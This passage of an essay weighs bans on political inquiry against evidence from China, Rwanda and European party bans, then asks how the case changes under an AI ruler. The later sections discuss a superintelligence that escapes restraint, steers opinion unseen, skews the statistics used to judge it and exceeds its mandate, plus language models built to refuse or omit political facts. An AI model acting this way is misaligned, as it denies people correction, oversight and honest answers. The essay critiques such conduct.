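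Long essays by named authors also seem to be censored more harshly than blog posts. *Censoring the Intellectual Public Space in China* (2023) examines a leaked database of 144,280 articles from a website for Chinese intellectuals. Censors had removed 5,406 of them. Articles arguing for alternatives to basic national policies were among the most likely to be removed, and the one-child policy was the most censored topic. The removal rate for articles on that policy peaked in 2008, 2013 and 2018, as the government reconsidered the policy, relaxed it and eliminated the agency that enforced it through a merger. According to the study, the government probably wanted to change course smoothly, so censors removed writing that didn't fit the new direction. This may have helped the government control the debate, but it seems to have had little to do with preventing violence.

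These studies show what officials thought was dangerous, but none of them measured unrest. Officials who expect punishment for letting something through have good reason to delete too much.

### Whether people look for what is forbidden

Banned writing can do harm only if people would read it and act on it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang tested this by giving students in Beijing free software to bypass China's internet controls. Access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students never activated the software, and fewer than 5 per cent of the active users regularly read foreign news.

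Chen and Yang encouraged some of the students for four months, first with newsletters and then with quizzes that paid $2.50 for answers they could find on the Chinese-language site of The New York Times. These students kept reading after the payments stopped, and about 23 per cent of them later paid to keep the software. By the end of the 18-month experiment, they trusted the central government about a fifth less than the unexposed students did. They were also more likely to think China's political system needed fundamental change.

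Yet they were no more likely to report taking part in protests. The biggest change in their plans was that the share intending to apply to graduate schools abroad rose by 13.5 percentage points, from about 21 per cent.

If the islanders are like these students, a ban on foreign books removes little danger in the short run. Most people wouldn't read the books, and those who did might emigrate before they rebelled. But the students were an elite with good prospects, and about a quarter of the participants dropped out before the end. Protest in China is also risky, so the experiment can't show what the students would have done where protest was safe. Chen and Yang's simulation suggests that encouraging every student, instead of a few hundred, could put substantial pressure on the regime.

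China's block of Instagram on 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, allowed researchers to study how people respond to sudden censorship. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2017) counted Instagram users in mainland China who attached their location to posts. The daily number fell by almost half, but about 53 per cent kept posting, which required software that evades the block. One such app rose from 1,229th to sixth in iPhone downloads in a day.

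The same software gave access to every other blocked site. New users joined Twitter, followed Chinese activists, read forbidden Wikipedia pages and discussed the Hong Kong protests, although most had only wanted to keep looking at photographs. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. They expect it mainly when a government suddenly blocks something people use every day, and they don't claim that censorship usually fails. A crisis can have a similar effect without a new ban. In *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found that people looking for news of the epidemic went on to see unrelated political material.

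This is a problem for the council, which would be most tempted to impose a sudden, sweeping ban in an emergency. A less obvious restriction would probably work better. Roberts told Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, that most users are impatient, so making something slightly harder to reach can greatly reduce how many people read it, while obvious censorship can draw attention to the hidden material. The island's library might therefore keep people ignorant of other constitutions by storing the books in another town, but these studies give no reason to think that doing so would save lives.

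The effect of deletion is also hard to separate from the effects of everything else a government does. Talgatova (2026) describes governments that restrict information while producing and steering it through state agencies, online platforms and proxies. If a country governed this way stays calm, deletion may have contributed little.

### When words did lead to killing

The strongest evidence for restricting speech comes from Rwanda, where the radio station RTLM urged Hutus to kill Tutsis during the 1994 genocide. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that received the station's signal with nearby villages where hills blocked it. He attributed about 10 per cent of participation in the violence, or roughly 50,000 people, to the station. Because hills block a signal regardless of a village's politics, this is much better evidence of cause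 than a comparison between countries.

Silencing RTLM would almost certainly have saved lives. But the station was calling for killings that were already under way, so every position on the island except perhaps Scanlon's earliest one would let the council stop it. People close to the president had founded and financed the station, so those best placed to close it supported it. The Rwandan evidence therefore supports a power to stop incitement much more than a power to stop debate about who should govern.

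### Repression and far-right violence

For political opinion in open societies, the best-known comparison links repression, as part of a combination of conditions, to more violence in northern Europe. In *Explaining Right-Wing Terrorism and Violence in Western Europe* (2018), the political scientist Jacob Aasland Ravndal studied 18 countries from 1990 to 2015 to find which combinations went with a lot of violence. In northern Europe, the combination was high immigration, weak electoral support for anti-immigration parties, and extensive public repression of radical-right activists and opinions. In southern Europe, it was economic hardship, a history of dictatorship and left-wing militancy.

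One explanation for the northern pattern is that people who can't get a hearing in ordinary politics are more likely to turn to violence. If so, s could be negative for some bans. Ravndal points out that measures that reduce far-right violence might also help far-right politics.

The evidence is only correlational. Countries may repress the radical right harder because its members are already violent, and "repression" here includes social exclusion as well as law, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bans. An open political outlet doesn't guarantee safety either. In Norway, the anti-immigration Progress Party won more than a fifth of the vote in 2009, and two years later a single far-right terrorist killed 77 people.

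### After a party ban

Spain is probably the best case for party bans. In 2003 its Supreme Court outlawed Batasuna, the political wing of ETA, an armed group that wanted an independent Basque state. ETA killed 23 people in 2000, three in 2003 and about a dozen more before it gave up violence in 2011. Much of the fall in killings came before the ban, while police in Spain and France were arresting ETA's leaders, so the ban can't explain all of it.

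The ban on Batasuna may still have helped. Its politicians wanted to return to elections, and in 2011 they founded a new party whose statutes rejected ETA's violence. Spain's Constitutional Court legalised it the next year. Spain penalised support for ETA's killings, but throughout this time other parties could campaign for Basque independence, the fundamental change to the existing order that ETA was killing people to achieve.

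Some other bans have not led to war. West Germany banned the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952, a year after it won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony. But the economy was growing fast, which gave the party's voters other reasons to accept the new republic. Turkey dissolved the Welfare Party in 1998, but the ban didn't reduce support for Islamist politicians for long. Some of the party's former politicians founded the party that won the 2002 election.

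In Algeria, the Islamic Salvation Front was close to winning a parliamentary election when the army cancelled the second round in January 1992. The authorities dissolved the party two months later, and the civil war that followed killed perhaps 150,000 people. The coup and mass arrests probably did more to cause the war than the dissolution, and nobody knows how the Front would have governed. Still, the new rulers had shown millions of voters that they couldn't get what they wanted by voting, and some of the party's supporters concluded that they should fight.

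In a 2007 article, the political scientist Tim Bale compared bans on political parties in Turkey, Spain and Belgium and found that they need not backfire. The cases suggest that a ban is safest when it targets a link to violence and leaves members a lawful way to pursue the same aim, but so few cases can't establish this.

### Ten people and a square

Even a ban that keeps the peace for years may cause trouble later. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran explained why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. When criticising a government is risky, people who dislike it pretend otherwise. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before that person will join in, and nobody can see anyone else's threshold.

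Suppose ten islanders have these thresholds, in a variation on Kuran's own example:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

The first islander protests alone. The second and third each need to see two protesters before they join, so they stay at home, as does everyone else. Then the council insults the second islander. She now needs to see only one protester, so she joins the first. Two protesters are enough to bring out the third islander, three are enough for the fourth, and so on, until one person's small change of mind has led to a revolution of nine people.

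A ban raises the thresholds because it makes protest more dangerous. If it adds three to each, even the first islander waits for three others, and the square stays empty. This does benefit a council that fears crowds, since the insult no longer sets off a protest. But if the council then governs so badly that everyone's original threshold drops to zero, the ban still keeps all ten waiting for three others, and the square is as empty as it was when most of them were content. If the guards one day seem unwilling to enforce the ban, the extra three disappears and all ten come out at once. Without the ban, the council would have seen the crowd grow and could have changed course or called the vote.

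About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, and the East German security forces held back. Within weeks the crowds grew to several hundred thousand. Kuran cites a survey taken a few months later in which 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

His model explains how such a surprise can happen but can't predict one, because the thresholds become visible only when people act. It also doesn't predict how violent a collapse will be. Governments fell with little violence in Czechoslovakia and East Germany, while more than 1,000 people died in Romania. Uncensored information doesn't always lower thresholds, either. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in 2009 that East Germans who could watch West German television were, if anything, more satisfied with their own regime, probably because it entertained them.

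A defender of the council could also point out that the East German state lasted forty years. The ban probably prevented unrest for most of that time, but border guards shot and killed people who tried to leave. Any assessment of how safe the order kept its people should include those deaths.

### The first years after a war

The council's best argument is that the island has only just stopped fighting, and some research supports it. In *Time to Kill* (2013), Dawn Brancati and Jack Snyder found that holding elections soon after a civil war made renewed fighting more likely. The risk was lower where the factions had disarmed, peacekeepers were present or one side had won decisively.

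This supports delaying the vote that the campaign in act 3 wants, at least until the factions give up their rifles. It doesn't show that people must also stop discussing the vote. Unlike a seminar, an election transfers power on a known date, which gives a losing faction a reason to fight.

Opening a closed order may be dangerous in itself. In 2001 Håvard Hegre and colleagues found that civil wars were most common in countries between dictatorship and democracy, and less common in those that were firmly one or the other. James Vreeland later showed that the usual measure of these in-between governments partly counted political violence, so some of the finding was true by definition. The rest is a correlation, but it still gives a council a reason to open the debate in stages, though not to keep it closed.

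### How to tell whether a ban worked

Governments ban things when they expect trouble, so violence or calm after a ban doesn't show what the ban did. The Rwandan hills helped researchers because they had nothing to do with politics. For bans on opinion, the nearest equivalent might be decisions that could easily have gone either way, such as court rulings decided by a single judge's vote. Researchers could compare places where a ban was narrowly upheld with places where one was narrowly overturned.

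Studies of whether bans on dissent make people safer would need to count deaths after one, five and twenty years because, if Kuran is right, a ban can look successful until shortly before it fails. They would also need to include people killed by the authorities, and to separate bans on armed organisations from bans on peaceful argument.

If deaths stayed lower for twenty years where bans on argument had narrowly survived court review, the council would have a much stronger case than it has now. If the benefit disappeared after a year or two, the evidence would favour only a short truce. Party bans are probably too rare for such a study, but governments restrict meetings, publications and associations far more often, and courts in many countries review those restrictions.

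## When the governing authority is an AI system

The members of the island's council are people who can misjudge a crowd, disagree with one another, and eventually die. Suppose the islanders replaced them with a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything, and its designers had made it act reliably for the islanders' good. No AI system governs a country today, but the case helps show how much of the argument for open inquiry depends on the ordinary failings of human rulers.

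### A ruler that could draw the line itself

Some people defend free speech because they distrust officials and want protection against bad rulers. They accept that it also protects some speech that a perfectly wise and honest judge would stop. Fixed laws are a similar compromise. They sometimes give results that nobody wants, but people accept them because they trust officials even less to make exceptions, and because they want to know in advance what is allowed.

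A benevolent superintelligence seems to make both compromises unnecessary. It could make the right exceptions and tell anyone who asked whether a particular seminar would get them into trouble. It might let the teacher's seminar run for years and postpone it only in the one week when holding it would set off a shooting.

Several earlier objections are weaker against a superintelligent ruler. Justice Jackson thought courts couldn't forecast the effects of political speech, but a superintelligence might be able to. Dahl and Joshi were describing human limits. Dahl doubted that any guardians could know enough to rule well, and Joshi thought that people who withhold evidence seldom know what else their audience could have learned from it. Mill's argument still holds in principle, since even a superintelligence can be wrong, but it might make so few mistakes that the islanders would make more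 by arguing.

The argument assumes, though, that the islanders already know the system is benevolent and will stay that way. To find that out, they would have to inquire into alternatives by examining how the system was built, comparing its record with what another government might have done, and listening to people who think it has gone wrong. If they end this inquiry once they are satisfied, they lose one of their main ways of noticing that they were mistaken or that the system has changed.

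A more capable system also has less need for a ban. If it can predict which seminar will lead to a shooting, it can probably predict who will shoot, and it could take away the rifles instead of banning the seminar. Howard's requirement that a restriction be necessary is therefore harder for a superintelligence to meet than for a council with twelve policemen.

A superintelligence might not need to ban inquiry into alternatives to its rule. If it could steer public opinion without breaking any law, it could leave every newspaper free and still get whatever result it preferred in a vote. The islanders would have a right to hold the seminar, but the seminar couldn't change anything. So it matters both whether an AI ruler permits the question and whether the islanders' answer could lead to its removal.

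### Protection from machine-made persuasion

A superintelligence couldn't protect the islanders from every harm by collecting rifles. Other AI systems might still persuade them of things they would reject if they had time to think. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in January 2026 that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash" their users.

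Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a test of machine persuasion in *Science* in 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. Training the models to persuade, or telling them to fill their answers with facts and evidence, made them considerably more persuasive. These methods also tended to make the models less accurate. But the participants were paid, and people may give a political chatbot less attention in ordinary life.

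The models in this experiment persuaded people largely by making factual claims, as honest people also do. This makes it hard to restrict manipulation while protecting reasoned argument. A model can also produce claims much faster than anyone can check them, so Brandeis's remedy of more speech may come too late even when nobody is calling for violence.

This is a good reason to regulate machines that talk. A government could require them to identify themselves, limit how many accounts one person may automate, or give people access to rival systems that check each other's claims. None of these rules would stop an islander from asking whether the island should have a different government. Letting the governing system filter speech would be riskier, because the most persuasive speaker on the island would then decide which other speakers people could hear.

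### Why knowing better doesn't make you the boss

The philosopher David Estlund rejects the argument's step from knowing better to having the right to rule, which comes before any question about speech. He calls this step the expert/boss fallacy, which Rost (2026) discusses in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. A doctor may know exactly what you should eat but has no right to make you eat it. Estlund accepts that some people know better than others about politics, but he denies that this gives them authority. He argues that political authority has to be justifiable to everyone with a reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

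The last part of Estlund's argument is harder to defend when the authority is a superintelligence. If it had predicted every flood and epidemic for thirty years, it would be unreasonable to deny its greater expertise on them. But people could accept all its predictions and still disagree about how much liberty to give up for a little more safety. Estlund's objection therefore seems strongest for questions about the basic order, which involve many such disagreements.

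Courts have already faced a small version of the problem. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but required warnings about its limits. Rost writes that the program could inform a sentence but not determine it. Judges can maintain that distinction because they can still form their own view of the defendant. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers. Judges would find it much harder to overrule a program that was nearly always right, and might eventually stop trying.

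### The pets of kind owners

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Robert Sparrow (2023), a philosopher at Monash University, makes a different objection, based on Pettit's idea that someone can dominate you without ever interfering. He starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that even the luckiest pet can roam the house only because its owner allows it.

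Sparrow considers a friendly AI that asks people what they want and then carries it out, like a civil service. He thinks this is fine as long as people can still stop it. He holds that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", so a government must listen to its citizens and lose its power if they remain unconvinced. The people who worry most about superintelligence generally expect that it could defeat attempts to restrain it. If they are right, such an AI might listen to everything people say and still keep its power even if it fails to convince them.

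A defender could say that a properly designed system would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow answers that people would still be dominated if it could harm them whenever it wanted to. He argues that they need a system that can't act against them, perhaps because it is designed so that it can never want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and adds that fixing its motives permanently would be dangerous if its idea of people's interests were slightly wrong. He concludes that anyone who expects superintelligence should reconsider whether to do the research at all.

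Carter and Kramer would reply, as they did about the gentle giant, that a power nobody will ever use doesn't take away anyone's freedom. But a designer's guarantee about a machine is probably less reliable than what neighbours learn by watching a giant for years. And if Sparrow is right, an AI ruler can't solve the problem by being tolerant, because the seminar would still depend on its permission.

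### Six tests of an AI government

Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, asks whether existing theories of government can cope with such a ruler at all. His imagined system is more modest than the island's. It has a defined job, such as checking compliance with treaties, humans may suspend or dissolve it, and they must renew its mandate periodically. He also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He then applies six tests, taken mostly from political theory:

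| Test | What it asks | What Rost finds for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself and face consequences? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is contested |
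| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience | Does everything else keep working if it breaks down? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

A structural failure would occur however engineers built the system, because it comes from the gap in ability. For legitimacy, Rost separates two reasons people might not understand a decision. They may lack the tools to see how the system reached it, which researchers might eventually provide, or they may see every step and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Only the second is structural, and Rost admits that his verdict on legitimacy changes if the first turns out to be the real problem.

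His most useful finding is that the tests can fail together. A central bank's reasoning can be hard to follow, but legislators can still question its governor, check whether prices are stable, and appoint someone else. But overseers who can't judge a superintelligence's work for themselves can't follow its reasons, hold it to account, or contest its decisions.

Under Raz's theory, people can follow an authority they don't understand if it has a good record. But a superintelligence could change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it could influence the statistics people use to judge it. It might even be the only one able to tell whether those statistics still measured anything important.

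The AI system's job would also tend to grow. Its boundaries would be vague from the start, parliaments that saw the system do well would give it more work, and in a crisis it would exceed its mandate and get approval afterwards. Rost compares this with Rome's dictators, whom the Senate appointed for at most six months. Cincinnatus dealt with his emergency in sixteen days and resigned, but the people around him expected him to resign and could make trouble for him if he didn't.

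One might object that Rost faults a machine for failing tests designed for human democracies. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so the tests aren't rigged. This only partly meets the objection, because someone who judges governments purely by results doesn't accept the tests on legitimacy and non-domination. Rost calls that view the strongest case for AI government, but he replies that someone other than the ruler must still judge the results. This seems right, and it counts heavily against banning the seminar, where some of that judging would take place.

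His analysis also covers only one system. Several superintelligences with different goals might check one another, and people might learn from their disagreements. They might also side with one another against the people, as legislators from rival parties sometimes do when voting on their own salaries.

### An order made permanent

Orders ruled by humans end partly because rulers die and partly because they need other people's cooperation. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, recalls David Hume's remark that rulers have only opinion to support them. They need soldiers to obey, officials to turn up for work and taxpayers to earn something worth taxing. East Germany's order collapsed within weeks of its security forces holding back one night in Leipzig. Ball thinks autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres could free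 a state from this dependence.

If so, an order could become permanent, which people who study the long-term future call lock-in. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of values without the drift that comes when each generation teaches the next, and that institutions run by such systems could pursue those values for millions of years.

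The longer an order lasts, the more harm can come from closing a question about it. Suppose an order has a flaw that kills 100 people a year. If the order lasts fifty years, the flaw kills 5,000 people, but if it lasts a million years, the flaw kills 100 million. The flaw is equally likely to exist in both cases, but failing to correct it kills 20,000 times as many people in the second. The same reasoning can support a restriction if open debate might let a faction install a worse ruler that nobody could ever remove. The prospect of lock-in therefore gives people a strong reason to avoid anything irreversible, whichever side proposes it.

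Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), suggest that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction, then take a long time to work out what future would be best before doing anything it can't undo. They call this the long reflection. MacAskill wants many different ways of living during it, and free speech so that better ideas can spread. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power. He also sees a paradox like Popper's, because people might have to make some rules permanent to stop anyone from making everything else permanent.

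The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a crazy bad idea in 2021. He argued that preventing irreversible actions anywhere would require something like a world government, and that those who ran it would have good reasons never to declare the reflection finished. Such a government might come to restrict speech, since a popular argument for settling other planets now would threaten the arrangement.

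The disagreement gets smaller if the limits apply to actions. A world that forbade anyone to install an irremovable ruler could still let people argue for one, much as a German professor may argue against the permanent clauses of the constitution. This wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks superhumanly persuasive machines could ruin the reflection just by talking, but that worry is a reason to restrict the machines and hardly any reason to restrict a teacher and twenty students. The same rule would have to protect criticism of democracy, because locking in today's democracies would also stop people from finding something better.

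### The argument between AI companies in November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand power to AI systems. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote early in the month that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence and that this requirement should limit progress in AI, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

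Three days later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The report also cited a February interview in which Amodei favoured letting AI make decisions where lives are at stake, along with his view that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse. A company spokesperson said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

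Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions, but that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimate government or self-rule in exchange. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, where he thinks more automation is often desirable. He also accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making different products.

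On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they describe keeping people in control as both the reason to build AI and the reason to limit it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they think even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what people want, could slip beyond human control. Sparrow would probably agree. But Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

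Amodei, Altman and Wang all publicly reject government by AI. Each also has a commercial reason to do so, since handing society to machines isn't popular. Outsiders can't easily verify what some Anthropic employees say in private. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds that Amodei's denial matches his other public statements, but argues that no company has a workable plan for avoiding a handover other than not building superintelligence.

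A handover might also happen without anyone choosing it. Ball describes how in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that gives his own views. If human managers only slow a company down, its owners will have good reason to remove them, and competition will push other companies to do the same. Ball says people in the industry expect human primacy to end in some such way but seldom say so openly, so he calls this expectation a silent consensus.

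Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is sensible but difficult to apply to speech. Removing posts from a website seems like a task, but if one system does it for most of a country, following instructions that no outsider has read, it controls what millions of people can say to each other about their government. A system that answers their questions has the same control, though less visibly.

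### Systems that answer questions

Today's AI systems already affect inquiry in this second way. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. That ban could cover the pamphlet in act 4, and an official could easily extend it to much of act 2.

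A technical document from 2024 set out how companies should test their models. Each company needed at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The company also needed at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, and the model could refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. To comply, a company therefore needed a model that would discuss the political system in a way officials would accept, rather than one that refused all political questions.

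For a 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to AI models from China and elsewhere. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of them and Baidu's refused 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and were more often wrong. For example, one described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

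Some of this may come from the training text, because the Chinese internet was censored before anyone trained a model on it. But the Chinese models also held back when the questions were in English, which suggests that their developers had adjusted them. The models in the study are now old, and the study didn't measure how the answers affected people's beliefs.

A user who is refused at least knows that there is something to look for elsewhere, but an answer that leaves out the main fact looks complete. Any visitor can compare the shelves of a library with missing books to another library's, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each person, so two islanders who ask about the council may get different omissions and never find out. As with the library, there is no written rule to challenge, and the developer can say, perhaps truthfully, that the model was only being brief. To show a pattern,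 someone has to put the same questions to many models repeatedly, as Pan and Xu did.

Some developers have published rules against this kind of steering. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, said that a model should have no agenda of its own. They counted leaving out viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics as ways of steering people. They also said that OpenAI would not allow its models to be used to erode participation in civic processes.

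Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, and notes that a system talking to so many people could have an outsized effect if it nudged them towards its own views. It also says Claude should be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. It observes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and tells Claude to refuse to be one of those "many hands", even if the request comes from Anthropic. It urges extreme caution about giving AI systems power that people could not take back.

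A model that followed either document would allow the seminar and probably help the teacher prepare for it. Both documents also let a business that uses a model limit what the model talks about, which is reasonable for an airline's booking assistant but less so for a country's only search engine. And both are promises by companies that can rewrite them. If an islander can ask an AI about other constitutions only because a company currently permits it, then under Pettit's theory she is in much the same position as the teacher under the unchecked council. A law or the ability to switch to a competitor could improve her position.

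### What would settle it

Part of this disagreement is about whether open criticism still finds mistakes when the ruler is much more capable than its critics. Researchers could test this before any AI system governs anything. They could plant hidden flaws in capable models, then give some of the models to a small team of private auditors and others to anyone who wanted to examine them and publish what they found. They could repeat the test as the models improved. If the public kept finding serious flaws that the auditors had missed, Mill's argument would apply to machines as well as to emperors. If private auditors did just as well, a closed review like Plato's assembly would look more reasonable. If both groups eventually found nothing, the researchers would know that both had missed the planted flaws, whereas outside an experiment it would be hard to tell whether there were any flaws to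 find.

Forecasts can also be tested. An AI system could predict in secret which meetings and publications would lead to violence, while the authorities did not interfere with any of them. If it was right far more often than human officials, very short and narrow restrictions would be easier to defend. Experimenters could test persuasion by having people listen to several rival systems argue about a question with a known answer, then checking whether these listeners ended up closer to the truth than people who had heard only one system or none.

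None of these experiments would answer Estlund's or Sparrow's objections. Someone who cares only about results should accept the limits an AI system places on inquiry if the system passes every test for long enough, but someone who thinks people are entitled to decide who governs them would still object, even if the system had never made a mistake.
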